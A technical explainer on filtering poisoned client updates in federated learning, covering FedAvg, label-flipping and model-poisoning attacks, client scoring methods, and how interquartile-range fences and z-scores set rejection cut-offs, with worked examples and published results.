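# Filtering Poisoned Client Contributions in Federated Learning with Interquartile-Range and Z-Score Tests

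## Federated learning and the poisoning problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the parties who hold it. Each party, called a client, is a device or an organisation. It trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for phones, where the useful data (typed messages, photographs) is private and bulky. Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri (*Toward provably private learning from federated data*, 2026). Groups of hospitals have used it to train models on medical records, and groups of banks have used it to train models on financial data to detect fraud. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes training a large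 language model across three US nuclear security laboratories.

Federated learning keeps the clients' data away from the server, so the server cannot check how each client trained. A client can train on false labels, or skip training and send numbers of its own choosing, and its file will have the same format as everyone else's. Corrupting the shared model through such contributions is called poisoning. One simple defence is to give each client a numerical score and drop the clients whose scores are far from the rest. The score might be the accuracy of the client's model, or the distance between that model and the shared one.

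### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg):

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains on its own $n_k$ examples for one or more passes, and arrives at a local model $w_{t+1}^k$.
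3. The client returns that model or, equivalently, its update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The examples never leave the client.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples. The average is the next global model.

In symbols, with the sums running over the clients in the round,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k .$$

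Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +0.5, +0.1 and −0.1. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the parameter moves by 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.06 = +0.02.

The long local training in step 2 reduces communication. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues needed 2,000 rounds to reach 85% accuracy with FedAvg. Ordinary training, with one exchange for every small batch of images, took 99,000. The drawback is that each update results from a lot of computation, and the server receives only the final result.

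In cross-device federated learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server selects a tiny fraction of them each round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are up to about a hundred organisations, and usually all of them take part in every round.

### Why a mean offers no protection

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, so each has a weight of one tenth. For a single parameter, nine honest clients each send an update of +0.2. The tenth is malicious, and its operator wants the parameter to fall by 1. If it sends −1, the mean is (1.8 − 1)/10 = +0.08, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends −10, the mean is (1.8 − 10)/10 = −0.82. The factor of ten cancels the weight of one tenth, so the attacker's change reaches the global model at full size, and the nine honest updates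 offset only 0.18 of it. The attacker can do this to every parameter at once.

An attacker who knows the other nine updates can remove even that remainder by sending −11.8, which makes the mean exactly −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general statement. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave in any way at all.) Let the server combine the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ as $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, with any fixed non-zero weights, and let $U$ be any result the attacker would like. A single client that sends

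$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

makes the combination equal to $U$. Changing the weights does not help unless the server sets the attacker's weight to zero, and for that it must first find the attacker.

Full knowledge of the other updates is a strong assumption, but Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* that an estimate is often enough. Late in training, honest updates are small and change little from round to round, so an attacker can estimate them from the global model's most recent change. They add that the damage from a single attack of this kind fades within a few rounds, possibly after just one.

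How much this matters in practice is disputed. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers have studied implausibly strong attackers. For systems with very many clients they consider it realistic that an attacker corrupts the data of at most 0.1% of them, or takes over the software of at most 0.01%. They then measured the accuracy of plain averaging under attacks of that size:

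| Dataset | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues read these results as evidence that even undefended averaging is highly robust. The middle column supports that reading, but the last column is harder to reconcile with it, since a loss of nine or ten points is large when only one client in ten thousand is malicious. It is easier to accept their other finding, that attacks by 1% of clients cause a loss of less than one point in most settings when simple defences are in place, such as a cap on the size of each update.

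### What attackers corrupt, and to what end

The two attack columns in the table correspond to two kinds of attacker access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack that inserts or modifies training examples. The client's software then trains as usual on the corrupted data. The most common form is label flipping, such as relabelling every handwritten 0 as a 9. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the parameters directly and can send any numbers, including an update multiplied by ten.

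Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes, because false data also produces an altered update. But model poisoning seems able to produce updates that data poisoning cannot. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, the gradient of the function max(x, y) with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no dataset can make honest training code produce a gradient of 7 there, while a model poisoner can submit 7 directly. However, data poisoning doesn't require breaking into the client's software, and an attacker can probably do it on many more clients.

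Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack causes errors on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the error depend on a trigger. For example, a model might label pictures of green cars correctly unless they contain a small visual mark, in which case it labels them "bird". Some backdoors instead use a natural feature of the image as the trigger, such as a car's green colour.

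These aims affect overall accuracy, the one figure most operators watch, in different ways. NIST considers untargeted poisoning usually detectable from ordinary performance metrics because it degrades them badly. That holds for crude attacks, but Shejwalkar and colleagues object that an operator whose model reaches 80% cannot know that 85% was possible, so a loss of a few points can go unnoticed for a long time. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a backdoor may not show up in the accuracy of either the global model or each client's model. It also cites experiments in which an attacker with 10% of the devices planted a backdoor while the server was running anomaly detection.

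### What an attacker controls and knows

Published results differ most from plausible deployments in the share of clients they assume an attacker controls. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, follow earlier studies in setting this share at 20%, and other studies go as high as 50%. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. When the share is small, most rounds include no malicious clients at all. If one client in ten thousand is malicious and the server samples 50 per round, a malicious client appears in about one round in 200.

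In a federation of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is 10% of the clients and takes part in every round. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) contrasts hospitals and banks, which are identifiable and have signed contracts, with phones, which are hard to vet. The operator therefore has the most recourse besides statistical tests in the setting where a single client can do the most harm.

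A given share of malicious clients has a larger effect when they coordinate. Several attackers can agree on what to send, or one attacker can register many fictitious clients, known as a Sybil attack. Blanchard and colleagues show that two attackers can defeat a rule that withstands one. Under this rule, the server selects the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, instead of averaging. The first attacker sends an extreme vector that pulls the centre of the whole group towards it, and the second submits a vector at the displaced centre, which the server then selects.

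According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022), the owner of one client can inspect the global model, the client's own trained model and the client's own data. Attacks differ widely in what they need beyond this. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simplest attacks need nothing from anyone else, others require the updates of honest clients, and some are built around the server's particular rule for combining or rejecting updates. Attackers who lack the honest updates can approximate them by training honestly on the data of the clients they already control.

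An adaptive attacker knows the detection rule and chooses contributions accordingly. Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's rule, as most work on defences does. This is ordinary caution in security work, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the rule leaks. By default, they also make the more generous assumption that the attacker can see every honest client's update.

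### Honest clients with unusual data

Honest clients can also send updates that differ from the rest, because their data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are, in effect, random draws from one common pool. In federated learning, data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. A phone holds what its owner typed, and a hospital holds records of the patients in its district.

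McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case that later work has often copied. They sorted the 60,000 training images in the MNIST set of handwritten digits by label, split them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks. Most clients therefore held only two of the ten digits. A client with only 3s and 8s trains its copy of the model to tell those two apart, and nothing in its data helps the model retain what it learned about the other eight digits. Its update points in a quite different direction from that of a client with only 1s and 7s, even though both clients are honest.

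Averaging still works when the data are uneven, but it takes longer. In one configuration, the shared model reached 99% accuracy after 34 rounds on evenly mixed data and after 350 on the two-digit split. Uneven data make detecting attackers even harder, because an honest client with an unusual dataset can send an update that looks faulty. The server also cannot find out in advance how uneven the data are, since it has no access to them.

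### Where the filter sits and what it takes for granted

An outlier filter works between steps 3 and 4 of the round, after the updates have arrived and before the server averages them. The server computes a score for every client and applies a cut-off, which it derives from the scores themselves by means of quartiles or z-scores. It then runs FedAvg on the set $A$ of clients that remain:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in A} \frac{n_k}{n_A}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n_A = \sum_{k \in A} n_k .$$

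In the example with ten clients, removing the −10 restores the mean to +0.2. Khan and colleagues call such methods metric-based filtering, to distinguish them from rules that compare updates parameter by parameter and from defences that shrink or reweight updates without discarding any. Metric-based filtering is appealing because it is simple. The decision depends on a short list of numbers, even when the model has millions of parameters. The approach rests on three premises.

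To filter poisoned contributions, the server must read each client's update separately. Plain FedAvg allows this, but secure aggregation does not, because it uses cryptography to reveal only the combined update. Operators have reason to want secure aggregation, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct private training examples from an exposed update, as *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes.

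Most clients must also be honest, because the filter determines what is normal from the clients' own contributions. The median, for example, is guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest values only while fewer than half of all values are corrupt. Beyond that point, attackers can place it where they like. The honest majority must hold among the clients in each round, which is a stricter condition than a majority in the population. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random each round, about one round in thirty will contain five or more attackers.

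Finally, the tests work only if harmful contributions look unusual and honest ones do not. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cautions that malicious updates can keep plausible values, distances and directions and still degrade the model. Honest updates can also be far from one another, as the two-digit clients show. Whether a harmful contribution looks unusual depends on which number the server computes. The −10 stands out by its size, but a backdoored model with ordinary accuracy will pass any filter that scores clients by accuracy alone.

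## Choosing what to measure for each client

The table compares five candidate scores for a round with $K$ clients.

| Score | Data the server needs | Cost per round | What it can reveal | Who can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reported by the client | None | Almost none | Little about a dishonest client | The client, at will |
| Distance or cosine similarity to the average update | None | One pass over each update | Unusual size or direction | The client, and colluders who move the average |
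| Accuracy or loss on a validation set | Labelled examples | $K$ model evaluations | General damage to the model | A client that knows the validation data |
| Accuracy per class | Enough labelled examples of every class | The same $K$ evaluations | Damage confined to one class | A client that knows the validation data |
| Change when one client is left out | Labelled examples | $K+1$ averages and evaluations | The client's effect on the combined model | The client and other clients |

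### Accuracy reported by the client

When filtering out poisoned contributions, the server cannot rely on clients to test their models on some of their own data and report the results, because a model poisoner can send any model and report 95% accuracy. *GTG-Shapley* (2021), which proposes a way of measuring clients' contributions, calls self-reporting straightforward but notes that it requires a strong assumption that clients are truthful.

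A client that poisons its data can truthfully report a high accuracy. If it relabels every 0 as a 9 and then tests its model on data with the same false labels, the measured accuracy will be high because the model has learned those labels. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) mentions trusted execution environments, protected hardware that can verify the code a device runs, as a possible remedy, though many devices are unsuited to them. Such hardware could stop a client from making up an accuracy figure, but the flipped labels would still produce a high one.

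Reported accuracies are also hard to compare between honest clients. A client that holds only 3s and 8s may report nearly 100% accuracy on its own data for a model that can no longer classify the other eight digits.

The same problem affects each client's reported count of training examples, which FedAvg uses without checking. *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) describes how a false count biases the global model towards the client that reports it. If nine clients have 1,000 examples each and a tenth claims 9,000, the tenth gets half of the total weight. Filtering on accuracy or distance does not correct false counts, so the server would also need to check or cap them.

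### Distance and direction of the update

The server can compute geometric scores from the updates alone. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average update, the distance and the cosine similarity of client $k$ are

$$d_k = \lVert \Delta_k - \bar\Delta \rVert_2, \qquad c_k = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \bar\Delta}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 \, \lVert \bar\Delta \rVert_2}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying an update by ten doesn't change its cosine similarity to other updates, and reversing all its signs doesn't change its length, so a filter that uses only one of these measures will miss one of these simple attacks.

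The reference point matters as much as the formula. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider measuring each update's distance from zero, but honest updates shrink as training converges, so a range that suits late rounds does not suit early ones. Measuring distance from the round's average adjusts for this shrinkage, but colluding attackers pull the average toward themselves. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the clients all send one vector, the honest clients all send another, and the two vectors are $D$ apart. The average is then $(1-p)D$ from the attackers and $pD$ from the honest clients. The attackers' distance is nine times the honest clients' distance when 10% of clients are attackers, one and a half times at 40%, and equal to it at 50%. A parameter-by-parameter median would not drift in this way, although the scatter among real honest updates blurs the separation before 50%.

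Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested a score based on cosine similarity in federations of five clients. With evenly mixed data and plain averaging, the score clearly distinguished a single attacker from the honest clients. The attacker scored 0.188 when it flipped labels, compared with 0.203 for each honest client, and 0.145 when it reversed its gradients, compared with 0.214. Scores for both attacks barely varied between runs.

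The score was less reliable when clients held different amounts of data. An honest client with 51% of the data scored 0.556, while an honest client with 6% scored 0.054. This is probably because FedAvg weights the average by data volume, so the largest client's update makes up about half of the average the server compares it with. A filter based on this score would rank small honest clients as more suspicious than large ones.

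Distance is also easy for an attacker to control. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe an attack that, during training, penalizes distance from the estimated average of the honest updates. Later systems still rely on similarity, sometimes with a safeguard. For example, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) can also weight the updates that pass its filter by similarity, which limits the effect of a borderline or misclassified update.

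### Accuracy against distance on MNIST

In 2020, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues compared filtering by distance with filtering by accuracy. They divided the MNIST digits among 1,000 clients, and the server randomly drew ten of them (1%) in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read 4s as 7s. A single attacker had very little effect, even when it multiplied its update by ten. Coalitions of 10% or more succeeded against an undefended server, even though each member only doubled its update.

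When the coalition made up 20% of clients, discarding outliers by their distance to the average protected the model worst of all the methods tested. Filtering by accuracy worked well, as did two rules that replace the average: the parameter-by-parameter median, and Krum, which selects the one update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. At 40%, the distance filter and the median failed, but the accuracy filter and Krum still worked.

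The filter's success with 40% attackers is surprising because an outlier filter needs an honest majority. When the server draws ten clients at random, attackers make up at least half of the group in about 37% of rounds. MNIST probably helped, since honest clients' models differ little on this easy task, and a model that misreads every 4 stands out by losing about ten points of accuracy. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to tasks with many more classes, where one corrupted class would reduce accuracy much less.

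Accuracy filtering required the server to have a labelled test set and to evaluate the model once for every client. Krum gave similar results without either and was singled out as particularly promising. But Krum discards all updates except one. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy this loses on CIFAR-10 when nobody attacks. Krum reached 60.3%, compared with 67.3% for plain averaging.

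### What a validation set has to provide

To score a client by validation accuracy, the server adds the client's update to the global model and counts correct answers on its own labelled examples. Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, used between 2,000 and 8,000 examples. They argue that such a set is feasible because it is much smaller than a training set and experts can assemble it. However, they took theirs from the test portion of the benchmark that supplied the clients' data, so it matched the task perfectly. An operator who adopts federated learning because the data cannot leave the hospitals or phones may have no comparable examples.

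The size of the set limits how small a difference the server can detect. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 1,000 examples is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 examples per class, the standard error for a single class is 4 points. Some of this error cancels out when the server compares clients, because every client's model is tested on the same examples, but a gap of a point or two is still weak evidence of a real difference.

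Loss is a finer measure than accuracy. Two models may both classify an image correctly, the first giving the right class a probability of 51% and the second 99%. Their accuracy on that image is the same, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Loss has no upper limit, though, so a confidently wrong model can produce a very large value.

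Some systems score each client by the change in accuracy its update causes. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), the score is the accuracy of the global model with the client's update minus its accuracy without it. The accuracy without the update is the same for every client in a round, so an outlier test flags the same clients as it would with plain accuracy. Using the change makes a difference only if the server compares it with zero, for example by rejecting every update that lowers accuracy. The paper warns that this is brittle with non-IID data, where a useful update from an unusual client can reduce accuracy when applied alone. It therefore compares each client with the others in the round.

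Two recent systems replace the server's validation data. In *SLVR* (2025), other clients check each update against their private validation data, using cryptography that keeps the data hidden, though some of these clients may be malicious. *FedFG* (2026) has the server test each client's classifier on synthetic features from a generator model. Since the server also builds that generator by aggregating client contributions, malicious clients may be able to influence the synthetic features as well as the classifiers being tested.

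Validation accuracy misses backdoors, so *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a score designed to detect them. Computing the score requires at most ten images on the server.

### Testing each class separately

An attack on one class can also disappear in an overall average. Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran into this with a method they call Average Accuracy Deviation Detection. The server evaluates every client's model and flags any client whose accuracy is too far below the average for the round. Honest clients differ more in early rounds than in late ones, so the permitted gap shrinks as training proceeds. In percentage points it is

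$$\varepsilon(x) = 1.6\; x^{-2/3}\,(3300 \ln x)^{1/3},$$

where $x$ is 2 in the first round and rises by one each round. The gap works out at about 13 points at first and about 5 by the sixteenth round.

Valadi and colleagues chose this curve to follow the spread they had observed among clients. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them poisoned, over 16 rounds, which produced 32 poisoned contributions and 128 honest ones. When the two clients randomly relabelled 900 of their 2,500 images, the method caught 16 of the 32 poisoned contributions and wrongly flagged 3 honest ones.

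It did much worse when the attackers relabelled only the images of one class, catching 6 of 32 poisoned contributions, again with 3 false positives. The attacked class made up a tenth of the test set, and the unpoisoned global model recognised 57% of its images, so a client that fails on the entire class loses about 5.7 points of overall accuracy. Two such clients in ten also lower the average, which leaves each only about 4.6 points below it. That is less than the permitted gap in all 16 rounds. The six detections probably came from damage to other classes.

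The second version computes each client's accuracy on every class and compares it with the other clients' average for that class. It caught 22 of the 32 poisoned contributions, still with 3 false positives. The extra check needs no further model evaluations, since the server only has to group the same predictions by label.

Accuracy on a single class is noisy, however. Even across runs with no altered labels, the global model's accuracy on this class varied between 57% and 65%. Valadi and colleagues therefore made the permitted gap for a class several times wider, using a factor of 4.8 by default and 4 in the run that caught 22. In the first round this allows a gap of more than 50 points. The average accuracy on a hard class can be lower than that, so even a client with no correct answers can pass.

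Neither version is good at detecting clients that do no work. When two clients returned the global model unchanged, the second version caught them 6 times out of 32, all in the first three rounds. This is unsurprising, since the global model is accurate. Such a client's update has a length of exactly zero, so measuring the length would reveal it immediately.

Evaluating ten models on 10,000 images took three to four minutes. Valadi and colleagues suggest that the server could average the models first, analyse them while the clients train, and then reject the next contribution from any client it flags. This saves time but lets the first poisoned update through.

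The paper acknowledges two limitations of its method. First, the curve depends on the round number and was fitted to one task. The paper proposes deriving the curve from the clients' scores instead, as quartile and z-score rules do. Second, the class check assumes that every client has examples of every class, and the method was not tested with uneven data. An honest client with only 3s and 8s would fail the check on the other eight digits.

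### Ranking and clustering validation scores

Two systems from 2025 keep the validation set but replace the fixed gap. Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, apply theirs to models that detect network intrusions. The server computes each client's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used for failure times, to the scores. For each score $v$ it calculates the cumulative probability

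$$F(v) = 1 - e^{-(v/\lambda)^\beta}$$

and keeps the $\mathcal{T}$ clients with the highest values.

The fitted curve has no effect on which clients stay. $F$ always rises with $v$, so the clients with the highest cumulative probabilities are those with the highest F1 scores. Since $\mathcal{T}$ is a fixed number, the server also removes the same number of clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking.

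Ranking by F1 still worked in the experiments, which used 20 clients, 15% of them malicious, with uneven data. In one test, the attackers altered a tenth of their examples of a single class. Without a defence, the share of that class the model recognised fell from 76.1% to 3.6%, while WeiDetect kept it at 74.6%. On the second dataset, the overall F1 score was about 92% with undefended averaging and 93% with WeiDetect, which again shows how little an overall score reflects damage to one class.

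With a tenth of the attacked classes poisoned, the server needed 10% to 30% of the available validation examples to beat rival defences on one dataset, but at least 90% on the other. It selected only examples that a model had already classified correctly with a probability above 90%. This keeps out mislabelled data, but also the borderline cases where subtle damage would probably appear first.

Kritharakis and colleagues let the number of rejected clients vary. Their server computes each client's loss on trusted data and divides the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. The procedure starts with the lowest and highest losses as centres, assigns every client to the nearer centre, and updates the centres until the groups settle. The server then averages only the low-loss group. In the tests, five of ten clients became malicious at round 15. The table gives the accuracy of the global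 model (%) when they flipped labels:

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.4 | 36.7 | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| Median | 98.4 | 41.3 | 66.4 | 33.2 |
| Krum | 97.6 | 48.7 | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 98.5 | 49.8 | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| Loss-based clustering | 98.5 | 98.4 | 67.0 | 64.9 |

Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best. On CIFAR-10 it matches loss-based clustering, so Kritharakis and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that their method is consistently better. The MNIST result is more informative because, when half of the clients send similar false updates, labelled data can show which half is honest, while distances alone cannot. A validation set can therefore remove the need for an honest majority, provided that the rule doesn't define normal as whatever most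 clients do.

Clustering always produces two groups, even when every client is honest. If five honest clients have losses of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.37, the server rejects the last two. Such rejections lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 without an attack, but the clients in that test had evenly mixed data and could easily replace one another. Kritharakis and colleagues leave uneven data to future work.

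### Leaving one client out

Accuracy and loss describe a client's model in isolation, whereas the operator cares about its effect on the combined model. A leave-one-out score measures this effect. If $v(S)$ is the validation accuracy of the model aggregated from a set $S$ of clients, the score of client $k$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(k) = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } k).$$

A negative score means the model is better without the client. In large groups, removing one client changes almost nothing, so all scores move towards zero. Pejo and colleagues limited their experiments to five clients partly for this reason.

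Measuring the effect of removing one client at a time can also miss collusion. Suppose two clients each send updates that would be enough on their own to make the model misclassify 4s as 7s. Removing either one leaves the error in place, so both score zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, addresses this by averaging a client's effect over all groups of other clients. Ten clients form 1,024 groups and twenty form more than a million, so practical versions evaluate only a sample.

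Scores of this type normally require the server to combine many different subsets of the updates, which secure aggregation prevents. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes two variants that work with the few combinations still available. One excludes each client's evaluation of itself, which makes the score harder to manipulate.

It is doubtful that contribution scores can identify attackers. In the label-flipping test of Pejo and colleagues, the attacker's sampled Shapley score was 0.192 and the honest clients' scores were between 0.191 and 0.222, with standard deviations of around 0.04 or more. When they replaced plain averaging with Zeno, a rule that keeps the updates with the best results on trusted data, the attacker's score rose to 0.210, higher than that of any honest client. Zeno had neutralised the attacker's update, so including it no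 longer appeared to do harm.

The cosine score also changed with the aggregation rule. Pejo and colleagues gave five clients increasing amounts of label noise, from none to completely random labels. With plain averaging, the clean client scored 0.215 and the noisiest 0.173. Krum reversed the order, with 0.188 for the clean client and 0.212 for the noisiest, probably because clients were now compared with a single client's update. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) also treats instability across aggregation methods as an established problem and tries to reduce it with additional samples. An operator who changes the aggregation rule should therefore recalibrate any filter that compares clients with the aggregate.

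Clients can manipulate these scores. Pejo and colleagues assumed an attacker that sees the other updates and knows the validation set. By training directly on that set, the attacker raised its leave-one-out score by an average of 214% in one round of a test on census data. This also improved the global model, so the researchers question whether it counts as an attack on the model. Validation data used for filtering must stay secret, because a client that has it can get a higher score than its own data would produce.

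A second attack lowered the score of a chosen honest client, and it worked with 1% to 3% of the validation set. The attacker's own score fell even further than the victim's, and the global model got visibly worse when the attack continued over many rounds. Other clients cannot lower a client's individual validation accuracy this way within a round, because it depends only on that client's model and the server's data. They can still influence the cut-off that the server derives from everyone's scores.

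## Setting the cut-off: fences, z-scores and their limits

Once every client has a score, the server derives a cut-off from the round's scores. Suppose the models of ten clients reach these accuracies on the server's validation set, in per cent:

55, 88, 89, 90, 90, 91, 91, 92, 92, 93

The client at 55 is malicious and the other nine are honest.

### Fences, z-scores and robust z-scores

The statistician John Tukey introduced fences in the 1970s as part of the boxplot, a simple drawing of how a set of numbers is spread out. A quarter of the scores lie below the first quartile $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above the third quartile $Q_3$. The interquartile range is $\text{IQR} = Q_3 - Q_1$, and a score counts as an outlier if it falls outside

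$$[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,\text{IQR},\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,\text{IQR}\,].$$

A quarter of ten scores is two and a half, so calculating the quartiles requires a convention. Much statistical software interpolates linearly, placing $Q_1$ at position $1 + 0.25(n-1)$ in the sorted list. For ten clients, this is position 3.25, which is a quarter of the way from the third score (89) to the fourth (90), so $Q_1 = 89.25$. The same method gives $Q_3 = 91.75$. The IQR is therefore 2.5, the fences are at 85.5 and 95.5, and the filter removes the client that scored 55.

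The z-score measures distance from the mean $\bar{x}$ in standard deviations:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j}(x_j - \bar{x})^2}.$$

The three-sigma rule flags any client whose z-score is above 3 or below −3. Here the mean accuracy is 87.1 and the standard deviation is 11.4, so the malicious client has a z-score of −2.8. The filter keeps this client because its accuracy is above the lower cut-off of 53.0.

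The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$r_i = \frac{x_i - \operatorname{med}(x)}{\text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = 1.4826 \times \operatorname{med}_j\, |x_j - \operatorname{med}(x)|.$$

Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation for large normal samples. The median accuracy is 90.5 and the median distance from it is 1.5 points, so the MAD is 1.4826 × 1.5 = 2.22. The malicious client has a robust z-score of −16, while the honest client at 88 has one of −1.1. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest a cut-off of 3.5 for the absolute value of this score. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, use 2.5. Both cut-offs would remove the malicious client and keep the honest one.

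### False positives when every client is honest

All three rules sometimes flag honest clients. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the rate in a very large round follows directly from the cut-off:

| Rule | Honest clients flagged, both sides | One side only |
|---|---|---|
| Two sigma | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Robust z-score, cut-off 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Fences at 1.5 IQR | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| Three sigma | 0.27% | 0.135% |
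| Robust z-score, cut-off 3.5 | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Fences at 3 IQR | 0.0002% | 0.0001% |

The fences at 1.5 IQR are equivalent to a cut-off of about 2.7 standard deviations. Walker and Chakraborti say in *An Asymmetrically Modified Boxplot for Exploratory Data Analysis* that a multiplier of 1.72 would match three standard deviations, and that Tukey may have chosen 1.5 partly because it is easier to calculate by hand.

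These rates are misleading for small rounds, because quartiles estimated from a few scores are imprecise and sometimes fall very close together. In simulations with normal data, Walker and Chakraborti found that the fences flagged 4.2% of values in samples of 10, 2.4% in samples of 20 and 1.0% in samples of 100. With ten honest clients, that is about two wrongful removals every five rounds, six times what the 0.7% figure implies. The three-sigma rule has the opposite problem. With ten clients it can never flag anyone, so its false-positive rate is zero.

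An operator may care more about how often a round contains any false positive at all. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report these probabilities for normal samples:

| Honest clients in the round | Fences at 1.5 IQR | Fences at 3 IQR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 23.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 52.3% | 0.3% |

The 19.8% is hard to reconcile with Walker and Chakraborti's 4.2% per value, since together they would imply about two false positives per affected round. Different quartile conventions are a likely reason. Iglewicz and Hoaglin use Tukey's convention, which for ten values takes the third value from each end as the quartiles. This gives a wider interquartile range than interpolation does, so fewer values are flagged as outliers. An operator whose software interpolates will probably see false positives in more than one round in five.

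Iglewicz and Hoaglin conclude that the 1.5 rule should only prompt investigation and should not be the sole reason for declaring a value defective. A filter that removes clients automatically uses the rule as its sole reason. Iglewicz and Hoaglin consider a multiplier of 3 conservative enough to serve as a test. In the example, it puts the lower fence at 81.75, which still removes the client at 55 but lets through an attacker with an accuracy between 81.75 and 85.5.

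The robust z-score also needs a higher cut-off in rounds with few clients. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, the cut-off that kept false flags to 5% was 4.19 for samples of 10 and 3.60 for samples of 40.

In large rounds the difficulty is the number of false positives. The fences flag about seven of every 1,000 honest clients, however obvious the real attackers are. Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025), in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, therefore let the multiplier depend on the number of values:

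$$k_n = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - 0.25/n)}{1.35} - 0.5,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula comes from Chauvenet's criterion, a nineteenth-century rule that rejects on average half a genuine value per sample, whatever the sample's size. In a simulated sample of 5,000 with two planted outliers, the ordinary fences wrongly flagged 46 values and the adjusted ones none.

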